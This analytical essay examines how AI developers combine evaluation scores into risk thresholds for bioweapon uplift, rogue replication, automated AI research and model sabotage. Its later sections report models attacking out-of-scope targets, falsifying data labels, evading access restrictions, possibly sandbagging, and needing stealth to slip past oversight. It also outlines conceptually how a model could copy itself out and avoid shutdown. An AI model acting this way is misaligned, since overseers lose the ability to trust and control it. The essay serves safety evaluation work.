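For three of the High evaluations, the mark is also a quantile, the 80th percentile of a group of experts, so the model has to do better than about four fifths of them. For Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, the mark is a consensus score, which is the score a group of experts gets when its most common answer to each question counts as its answer. A consensus usually beats most members of the group because people make different mistakes. If five people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time.

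On ProtocolQA, the choice of percentile decides the result. In December 2025, OpenAI gave the median expert's score as 42%, which is below Astra's adjusted score of 45.4%. Using the median for ProtocolQA changes the count as follows:

| Treatment of refusals | Current marks | Median mark for ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (raw score) | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Leave out | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
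| Count as successes | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

With the median mark and either adjustment, Astra would cross the High threshold even under a rule that requires it to pass all four evaluations. But its adjusted score on the fourth, ProtocolQA, is less than four questions above the median on a 108-question test, a difference that could easily be chance.

The High threshold concerns help for novices, who would gain a good deal from an adviser as good as an ordinary expert, so the median expert score is a more natural mark than the 80th percentile. The best argument for the 80th percentile is that written tests overstate how useful a model's advice is in a laboratory, so a model should have to score higher on them. But a higher mark also misses more models that could give novices dangerous help. OpenAI uses this less cautious mark but treats refusals cautiously, and there is no particular reason to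 expect the two choices to cancel out.

The expert groups are small, with 36 people for virology, 19 for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. With 12 people, one standard method puts the 80th percentile between the third- and fourth-best scores, so two people largely determine the mark. Even if the 12 were a random sample of experts, there would be a 7% chance that all of them were below the true 80th percentile. The small sample hardly matters for TroubleshootingBench, because Astra's adjusted score is 27 points above the mark. On ProtocolQA, Astra is about 9 points below the mark. If experts' scores follow a normal distribution with the reported median and 80th percentile, the mark has a standard error of about 5 points, so testing a different 19 scientists could have changed the result, though that is unlikely.

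OpenAI has also described the marks inconsistently. In December 2025, it called the 54% for ProtocolQA a consensus baseline, but in September 2026 it called the same figure the 80th percentile. For virology, it used a median of 22.1% as the comparison in December, but it now uses 31%. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) have proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations that covers how the results inform decisions. It would help if any such report clearly defined each mark.

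### One bottleneck or several

Counting makes sense if the evaluations are repeated measures of one ability, which is roughly how OpenAI justifies the High set. It thinks one of the main bottlenecks for novices is learning laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and *tacit knowledge* (know-how that people rarely write down), and all four evaluations test these. An average would then be reasonable too, and it would put Astra over the threshold even without adjusting for refusals, since the average raw score is 52.2% and the average mark is 50.4%. However, averaging treats a point on one test as equivalent to a point on another, which is not really true.

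Astra scores below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA but far above it on TroubleshootingBench, which is a little puzzling because ProtocolQA asks about well-known published procedures and TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished ones. If ProtocolQA measured a separate skill that novices need, Astra's low score would be a reason to classify the model as below the capability threshold. A peculiarity of the questions or the grading seems a more likely explanation. OpenAI could check whether the four scores rise and fall together across its models.

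The count also depends on which evaluations OpenAI keeps. It is considering retiring two of them, TroubleshootingBench and Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, because they may be saturated. Without them, Astra would be above the mark on one of two evaluations, which is no longer a majority.

A novice may face other bottlenecks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, lists five abilities to assess, including help with acquiring materials and with releasing a weapon. It recommends basing the decision on cumulative evidence but says it is still unclear which combination is enough. If a novice needs help with several of these steps, the step where the model helps least matters most. OpenAI's tacit knowledge test has questions on all five stages of creating a biological threat, but its single score could hide a complete failure at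 one stage.

Still, the High threshold requires only "meaningful" assistance. A model could provide that by removing the largest bottleneck, even if it did nothing about the others.

### Zero of four at the Critical level

The Critical evaluations test whether a model can predict the results of biological experiments, mostly using unpublished data:

| Critical evaluation | Astra | Helpful-only version | Mark |
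|---|---|---|---|
| AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction | 0.528 | not reported | 0.600 |
| SHP2 Protein Function Prediction | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 Cell-Entry Screen | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Phage–Plasmid Co-evolution (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

No choice of *k* would change this verdict, because even the best result falls short of its mark. But OpenAI describes the marks as preliminary, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If the mark for the first evaluation had been 0.5, the count would have been one of four, and OpenAI has not said what it would have concluded from that.

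A majority rule would be risky. A model meets the Critical threshold if it either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or completes the whole process of making a threat without human intervention. All four evaluations relate mainly to the first condition, and they cover different kinds of prediction. An expert who can already do everything else might need help with only one of them. In that case, one score above the expert baseline should be enough to trigger at least a fuller assessment.

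One high score would not prove that the model is Critical, though. OpenAI expects several bottlenecks at this level, including creative ideation, which none of the four evaluations tests. For the same reason, four low scores are better evidence against the first condition than against the second.

For SHP2, OpenAI's summary table uses the higher of the two versions' scores. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4. According to the model's *System Card* (2025), the report to decision makers included every score achieved by any version of the model from training, because different versions were strong in different areas. The best scores for each ability may together describe a model that doesn't exist, but that is acceptable for an upper bound.

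OpenAI also reported results on two older Critical evaluations that it is retiring. Astra was far below both thresholds, so retiring them did not affect the verdict. Astra scored zero on one of them, Hard-Negative Protein Binding Prediction, down from 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each problem had one correct candidate among five, so random guessing would score about 20%. The zero therefore probably reflects Astra's approach to the test more than its knowledge.

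SecureBio's tests show how an overall score can hide an improvement in a model's best responses. On its Advanced Screening Evasion test, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.728, almost the same as Sol's 0.726. But one of Astra's responses was the first SecureBio had seen that earned full credit on both grading criteria. Expert reviewers were unsure whether that response would be practical, so it is weak evidence of danger. Still, an attacker with enough expertise to recognize the best response would care more about it than about the average.

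### What trials with novices can show

Written tests cannot show whether a novice can put the answers to use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 people who had little or no experience of laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that represent the laboratory skills a novice attacker might have to learn.

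The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Participants could retry each task as often as they liked, and one successful attempt was enough to complete it. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

Other results were more favorable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people in that group reached the step. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). So the models may have helped people get further without helping them finish.

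The trial was too small to settle the question. When planning it, Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% to finish with it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who had thought a doubling as likely as no effect should therefore lower its probability only from 50% to about 40%. For a tripling, the probability would fall to about 22%.

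The average effect is even less informative about the most successful users. Suppose AI would let 2% of novices succeed who would otherwise fail. A group of 77 would contain one or two such people on average and none 21% of the time, so the trial could not reliably detect them. Yet if many people have access to a model, those 2% could account for most of the added danger. Detecting a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, with 80% power would take at least 250 people in each group.

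There is some evidence against a hidden group of exceptional users. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were no more successful, and that the effect of AI did not clearly depend on reasoning ability or previous experience with biology or AI. But they could check this for only one task, because too few people completed the others.

The models in the trial are also more than a year older than Astra, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Still, the trial gives good reason to expect false alarms from written tests. AI models were already outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks in 2025, yet AI did not give novices a clear advantage in the laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change its High verdict. A null result from a trial of this size with newer models would not be enough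 to justify a change, since such a trial could easily miss a large effect.

### Anthropic's higher threshold

Anthropic calls its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. It treats its most capable models as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called the CB-2 verdict "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For Mythos 5.1 in September, it reached the same verdict "with some uncertainty".

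The threshold's wording makes a large difference. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, which seems to fit the old wording. The new wording works more like an all-of-n rule, because a model can help an expert by being good at one part of the work but must be good enough at every essential part to replace the expert.

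The November evidence on Mythos 5.2 fits this pattern. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which people used the model on two research scenarios. Most participants said that without it they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how novel its ideas were.

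It makes sense to base the decision on the best feasibility score, since feasibility appears to be the weak point and a single workable plan could be enough. But the best score from a small exercise can be too low. Each scenario had 16 participants, and so at most 16 teams. If one team in twenty could produce a feasible plan with the model's help, there would be a 44% chance that a group of 16 teams included none that could.

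Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but wants to know what score would have put it over that threshold. He also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also accepts the verdict on that earlier model, but objects that it relied on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. If one expert in five would have found a dangerous use of the model, a group of three would miss it about half the time.

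The review also suggests that elicitation was weak on an automated design task. The model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50, and the review estimates that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the resources. It also criticizes Anthropic for not disclosing any outside assessment of chemical and biological risks, although the company had given outside testers access to a similar version of the model to assess other risks.

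*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protections against novel weapons even though it judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2. The paper proposes keeping the existing thresholds and adding warning levels that depend on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. A count could work well for these warnings, even if the final threshold requires every ability. For example, Anthropic could commit to a new assessment as soon as any report scores 5 out of 10 for feasibility.

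## Autonomy and automated AI research

A model could be dangerous even without a malicious user. It might escape its developer's control, pay for its own computers and keep copies of itself running, a threat called *rogue replication*. It might also speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep up. METR treated these as separate threats when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the two require different aggregation rules.

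To survive without help, a model has to copy itself out, find computers that can run it, earn or steal the money to pay for them, and avoid being shut down. Failure at any step ends the attempt, so, as in any attack chain, the model's overall capability depends on its minimum performance across the steps. Within each step, its maximum performance across methods is what matters, because a model that is good at fraud doesn't also need to be good at honest freelance work.

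The threshold for the weakest step should depend on how many tries the model gets, and copies of a model can keep trying. If each copy makes 30 attempts to set up another before someone shuts it down, and 5% of attempts succeed, each copy leaves 1.5 new ones on average and their number grows. If 3% succeed, each leaves 0.9 and they eventually die out. A success rate that looks low on a test can therefore be enough for the copies to keep spreading.

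### The slowest part of research

Research can speed up even if AI doesn't help with every part of it. Suppose activity *i* took a share *w*ᵢ of the total time before AI, and AI makes it *s*ᵢ times as fast. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*w*₁/*s*₁ + *w*₂/*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ/*s*ₙ)

The overall speed-up is the harmonic mean of the speed-ups for each activity, weighted by the share of time each took before AI. For example, if four activities each took a quarter of the time and AI makes them 50, 20, 10 and 1 times as fast, the ordinary average is about 20, but research as a whole is only 3.4 times as fast. Someone using the minimum, 1, would wrongly conclude that research had not sped up.

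Making the first activity 100 times as fast instead of 50 would hardly change the overall speed-up, but making the last one twice as fast would raise it to 6. If AI did the first three activities instantly but still could not help with the last, the speed-up would be 4.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats a fivefold speed-up in AI development, sustained for several months, as one sign that a model has reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement. A developer can rule out a fivefold speed-up with good evidence that AI cannot speed up one activity that takes more than a fifth of development time. It does not need low scores on every activity. To rule out a doubling, the activity would have to take more than half the time.

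The formula assumes that the activities happen one after another and that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. A commenter discussing Anthropic's own estimates on Redwood Research's blog points out that people do more of the work that AI speeds up. If the researchers in the example now spend equal time on all four activities, they produce what would once have taken about 20 times as long. But they may not have thought all that extra work worth doing before, so the gain is equivalent to between 3.4 and 20 times as much researcher time.

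Progress also depends on how long experiments take to run. If half of the time needed for progress is spent waiting for experiments, making researchers four times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.6. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. The company expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of research activity because of such bottlenecks.

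### From a 50% rule to saturated tests

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined early signs of autonomous self-replication as an average success rate of 50% across a list of tasks. This was a reasonable warning sign but would have been a poor test of the ability itself. A model that always solved half the tasks and never the others would meet the threshold, even if it lacked a skill it needed to survive.

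Critics objected to the words "as defined by" because a model would then lack, by definition, any ability that Anthropic's testers failed to bring out. One critic suggested defining the threshold by the underlying capabilities and treating the tasks as ways to measure them. This would oblige a developer to act on other evidence of danger even if the model scored 40% on the tasks.

By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had beaten the best human results on every automated research task in Anthropic's suite, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the model's system card. It made one program 399 times as fast, compared with 190 times for Claude Opus 4.6, and passed 77% of the tests in a task about writing a compiler. It would have exceeded the human marks even under an all-of-n rule. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the automated research threshold, but with less confidence than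 for any earlier model.

That verdict is defensible, because the tasks had clear goals and automatic scores. A model that failed them was unlikely to automate research, but one that passed could still be held back by work the tasks did not cover. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was weak at managing week-long projects, checking its own results and judging which ideas were worth pursuing. In one case, it ran about 160 experiments with identical code and recorded a lucky result as a new best. Researchers who have to catch such mistakes lose some of the time they save through faster experiments.

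Once a model passes every test, the developer needs harder tests or another kind of evidence. For example, METR and Epoch AI gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic also surveyed its own employees. In 2025, it could rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached the threshold if most respondents thought the model could not automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive.

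The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that this rule could easily let a dangerous model through. He argued that if a quarter of employees thought the model could do a junior researcher's job, that would already be strong evidence that it might. He wanted a lower cutoff, the exact wording of the questions, and more than a week or two for employees to try the model before answering.

Whether he is right depends on how often people say yes about models that can't do the job. Suppose 40% of employees would say yes about a model that can and 10% about one that can't, and that they answer independently. The table compares two rules for a survey of 18 people:

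| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (10 of 18) | 87% | almost 0 |
| About a quarter (5 of 18) | 9% | 3% |

Under these assumptions, five yes answers out of 18 multiply the odds that the model can do the job by about five. If only 2% would say yes about an incapable model, they multiply the odds by more than 5,000. But if 60% would say yes about a capable model and 10% about an incapable one, five yes answers divide the odds by about five, because the other 13 people said no. Even then, the lower mark is the better rule, since it would almost never miss a capable model, while a majority rule would miss one 26% of the time.

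Employees may also disagree because they do different work. If the five who say yes all train models and the others build products, the model may have automated one kind of research job completely. A developer should therefore report the answers by type of work as well as in total.

Greenblatt agreed with the verdict on Opus 4.5, but mainly for reasons outside its system card, including METR's measurements and an assumption that the model was not a large jump from earlier ones. Someone who replied questioned that assumption, suggesting that Opus 4.5 might have had much more reinforcement learning (training by reward) than its predecessors, but did not defend the majority rule.

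In the survey on Mythos Preview, one of 18 people thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and manage long tasks. Those four are 22% of the group, close to Greenblatt's quarter, although the question was about a future version of the system. With so few people, the true share could be from 6% to 48%.

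Anthropic also estimated that the model increased productivity about fourfold. If most of the employees surveyed had given an answer that high, the model would have failed the second part of the rule used for Opus 4.5. Anthropic correctly argued that a fourfold gain in productivity does not make overall progress four times as fast. But the threshold of a threefold gain was presumably meant to leave some margin for that difference.

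OpenAI asked researchers a question that may be easier to answer, which was how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep AI coding agents. The median answer was 40%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If 60% of the team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make people about 1.7 times as productive. The answers are still hypothetical, and a manager offered the trade might choose differently.

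### What researchers hand to agents

OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The rates varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models for users.

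Averaging the speed-ups that these success rates imply gives the wrong overall speed-up, so it is better to average the success rates themselves. Suppose an agent tries every task first, and people notice when it fails and redo those tasks from scratch. If the agent succeeds 79% of the time, people are left with 21% of the work and finish 4.8 times as fast. If it succeeds 25% of the time, they finish 1.3 times as fast. The average of those speed-ups is 3.0, but if the two kinds of work originally took equal time, people still have to do 48% of the total and are only 2.1 times as fast overall. The average success rate, 52%, gives the right answer as long as the evaluator weights each task by the time it would take a human.

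People also have to check the agents' work. With a 46% success rate, agents make people 1.9 times as fast if checking takes no time, but only 1.6 times as fast if checking each result takes a tenth as long as doing the task. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March does not measure the models' improvement alone. If researchers now delegate harder tasks of the same length, the rise understates that improvement.

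*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam estimated from benchmark trends that the best models had an 80% time horizon (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) of 26.7 hours on September 1. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

The choice of success rate has a large effect on this comparison. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two bands of task length gives a 50% horizon that more than doubles from March to October, from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, and an 80% horizon that barely changes, from about 13 minutes to 16. The figures are rough because each curve rests on two points and the 80% horizons lie far outside the measured range.

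Real assignments can also fail for reasons unrelated to ability, such as unclear instructions or missing permissions, and these failures distort the 80% horizon most. For automated research, the 50% horizon or the average success rate is usually more informative, because people can redo failed tasks. The 80% horizon matters more for long projects in which an early mistake can spoil later work.

### Tests that cannot keep up

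METR has had trouble measuring the newest models on its own tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough for it. A developer with a threshold of 24 hours could not have told whether the model had crossed it. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more had a measured human time, and the rest used estimates.

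METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A count of useful designs would have missed this improvement because it would have stayed at zero.

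These open-ended tasks may cover the part of research that matters most in the speed-up formula. Models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, so work that only people can judge takes up a growing share of the remaining time. A developer that tests only what it can score automatically will therefore tend to measure the activities that AI has already sped up. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in work that people must judge to remain hard to establish.

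Another approach is to measure speed-up directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training script run faster, each with a randomly assigned model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up. This was a pilot on one task with a clear goal. If such work takes up a quarter of researchers' time and nothing else changes, switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 would speed up research by about 13%.

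### A threshold based on the rate of progress

If evaluators can't measure every part of research, they can instead check whether AI is improving faster than before. Anterola and colleagues propose this for automated research because, unlike cyberattacks or biological weapons, it has no single route to harm that they could model. The evaluator measures AI progress, fits a baseline trend, and checks whether a new model departs from it. They write that such a threshold would cover the language Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already use.

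A major advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require estimates of time shares, because the rate of progress already reflects every bottleneck. It also depends less on exact scores. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long tasks take people. Some changes moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but none moved their doubling time by more than 10%. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR updated its suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

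Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the baseline used to measure progress. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date at which it split the trend. The speedup would therefore exceed a threshold of two with some dates but not others. Outsiders cannot easily check the calculation against Epoch AI's public scores, because Anthropic relies mostly on internal benchmarks and the two scales are not directly comparable.

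A recent baseline can also hide an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. A developer that sped up by the same amount and then doubled its pace would be progressing 3.8 times as fast as before April 2024, but a baseline starting that month would show only the doubling. The developer should fix the baseline in advance and not move it forward each year.

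A change in the trend also takes time to detect. Suppose the index normally rises 15 points a year, and single models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the pace doubles, it will take almost five months for new models to score 6 points (two standard deviations) above the old trend. By then, the developer will have made as much progress as it would have made in almost ten months at the old rate. A threshold on the rate of progress therefore needs an earlier warning, such as a rise in the share of research tasks that agents complete.

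### Does the cause matter?

Anthropic accepted that the trend had steepened before Mythos Preview but concluded that human research, not AI, was the cause. The latest outside evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less reassuring. After seeing internal data and unreleased benchmark scores, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to a summary by Globaia. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

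If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, depending on whether the causes multiply or add. With METR's wider range, the figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Naam describes Anthropic's threshold as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. The central estimate is just below that, so Anthropic would be below the threshold if only the best estimate counted. But the range includes a doubling, so Anthropic could not rule out having reached the threshold.

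METR also found that AI mostly helps researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. This matters less for a threshold about research speed than for one that requires AI to replace researchers, since assistants can double the pace of research without replacing anyone.

The rate of AI progress alone should be enough to trigger stronger safeguards or a fuller assessment. If progress has doubled for any reason, safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability. Attributing the acceleration to AI also requires much more judgment than measuring the rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. There is still a good argument for counting only the acceleration that AI causes, because AI that speeds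 up research produces better AI, which can speed up research again, while a one-off human discovery has no such effect. The cause can therefore help decide what to do after the rate has triggered a response.

### Limits on several measures

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use *pretraining loss* to help pace development. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Companies could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and pass each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

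In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is useful but has three drawbacks as a limit. It does not capture what a model learns during reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Developers can change the loss by altering how they train the model or format the test. A limit on loss could also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

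oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists the figures behind the first point:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

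Kaplan therefore wants to combine measures of general capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists related measures for public reporting: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The first is easy to misread as a measure of speedup. If AI writes 90% of the code, but coding used to take 30% of researchers' time, research is at most about 1.4 times as fast.

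Averaging such different measures would let good oversight scores offset a dangerous rise in capability. An all-of-n rule, under which a company pauses only when every measure is past its limit, would be easy to avoid, because the company could continue as long as it kept one measure within its limit. For example, if the limits covered loss and the capability index, it could keep loss just above its limit and put all its effort into reinforcement learning. An any-of-n rule, under which a company pauses when any measure is past its limit, prevents this but lets the least reliable measure stop development by itself. Companies would therefore need to agree on a way to correct a faulty measure before it blocked anyone.

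## Sabotage by the model itself

A model that does much of a developer's work could sabotage it, for example by hiding flaws in code or distorting the results of safety research. Tests for misuse can focus on what a model is able to do, because the people misusing it already intend harm. To assess the risk of sabotage by the model itself, the developer also has to judge what the model tends to do.

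Sabotage requires both the ability and the tendency, so a developer can rule it out by showing that the model lacks either one. Ability and tendency need different aggregation rules. Sabotage takes several skills at once, so the model's lowest score among them limits its ability, whereas its tendency varies with the situation and should be judged by the worst one.

### When low scores may be deliberate

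Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, defeats even an any-of-n rule. If a model sandbags on every attempt, its maximum score will be too low however many attempts it gets. A high score is still good evidence of ability, but a low maximum no longer shows that the ability is absent.

Google looked for sandbagging in Gemini 3 Pro with automated checks in every risk area, and staff also read transcripts from the tests of AI research and misalignment. They found cases where the model recognized that its environment was artificial, but none where it underperformed as a result. Such searches are not conclusive, because Astra could sandbag undetected when OpenAI instructed it to.

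To sandbag well, a model has to recognize the test and fail believably. A model that is poor at both can't do this reliably, so its low scores are probably accurate, but a model with both skills could get the same scores by sandbagging.

A newer model scoring lower than its predecessors is one warning sign of sabotage. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the Gemini 2.5 models on Oversight Pattern, a test of how well a model can act without raising suspicion. The drop may have a cause other than sabotage, but until further tests explain it, evaluators can use the older models' score as the upper estimate, as with GPT-5.2-Codex on Cyber Range.

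### The skills that sabotage requires

Google argues that a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions: basic *situational awareness*, which is the ability to work out and use details of its own circumstances, and *stealth* at the level of the best humans, which is the ability to get around basic oversight. Both abilities belong to a single requirement set, so the weaker one determines whether the model meets it. A low, accurate stealth score can therefore support a rule-out even for a model with excellent situational awareness.

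Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. In one awareness challenge, the model could finish its task only by noticing that its settings limited the length of its output and then changing them. Google concluded that the model was below the threshold, but its report doesn't specify how many challenges a model must solve to reach it. Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the threshold if the rule were one challenge of each kind, or a quarter of each kind, but would be well below it if the rule were half of each kind.

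Under Google's argument, the number of challenges a model must solve might differ for each ability. Basic awareness is enough, so solving a few awareness challenges might meet that requirement. The standard for stealth is much higher, but a saboteur may need only one kind of opportunity, so reliable success at a single stealth challenge could matter. Google gave the model 50 attempts at each challenge. One success in 50 would be some evidence of awareness but much weaker evidence of stealth, because the 49 failures might expose the model in real use.

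Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google judged that this tendency was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. That reasoning is valid when harm requires both ability and tendency, but Google's conclusion has no other support if the tests underestimated the model's ability.

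Google DeepMind has since made stealth and situational awareness one of the Tracked Capability Levels in its framework. A model that reaches this level gets periodic risk assessments, which can consider its tendencies, and the company can accept the risk if it finds the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that sabotage would require. A model that sandbagged on the ability tests might never trigger these assessments, so it would be safer to test tendencies regardless of the ability scores.

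### Tendencies and the worst setting

OpenAI published results from two outside groups that tested how Astra tends to behave. The AI Security Institute gave it difficult simulated hacking challenges and counted the runs in which it attacked targets outside the assignment, such as open-source software projects. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it a simulated research task and counted the runs in which it falsified data labels.

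| Setting | Bad runs | Total runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, instructions silent about internet use | 60 | 499 | 12% |
| Hacking, instructions more explicitly forbid internet use | 2 | 500 | 0.4% |
| Research task | 17 | 10,000 | 0.17% |
| Research task, prompt explains the harm from false labels | 0 | 20,000 | 0% |
| **All settings pooled** | **79** | **30,999** | **0.25%** |

The rate in the worst setting is almost 50 times the pooled rate. Another 100,000 clean runs of the last kind would reduce the pooled rate to 0.06% without any change in the model. A company that uses Astra for hacking work with unclear instructions should plan for a rate closer to 12%.

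Judging a model by its worst setting applies minimax to settings and can be too strict for the same reason. With enough effort, testers can probably construct a setting in which almost any model misbehaves. The developer should therefore count only settings that could plausibly occur in use, and only misbehavior above a stated severity. In another OpenAI test, Astra tried to get around warnings and access restrictions in 19% of runs, but the stakes were low in most of those situations.

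It is also unclear how well the 12% figure predicts behavior in real use. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded this, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their permitted limits.

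The worst setting shows that a tendency exists, but estimating the number of incidents also requires knowing how common that setting is. If one task in 10,000 resembles it, a 12% rate produces 12 incidents per million tasks.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model behaves well in all *n* independent test runs. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

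*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Incidents per million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is weaker if the runs are not independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a standard correction that divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. If 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios with ten runs each, and the correlation is 0.1, they count as about 158 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. If all ten runs of a scenario always give the same result, the bound is about 10%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but it gives a good reason to add new scenarios rather than repeat old ones.

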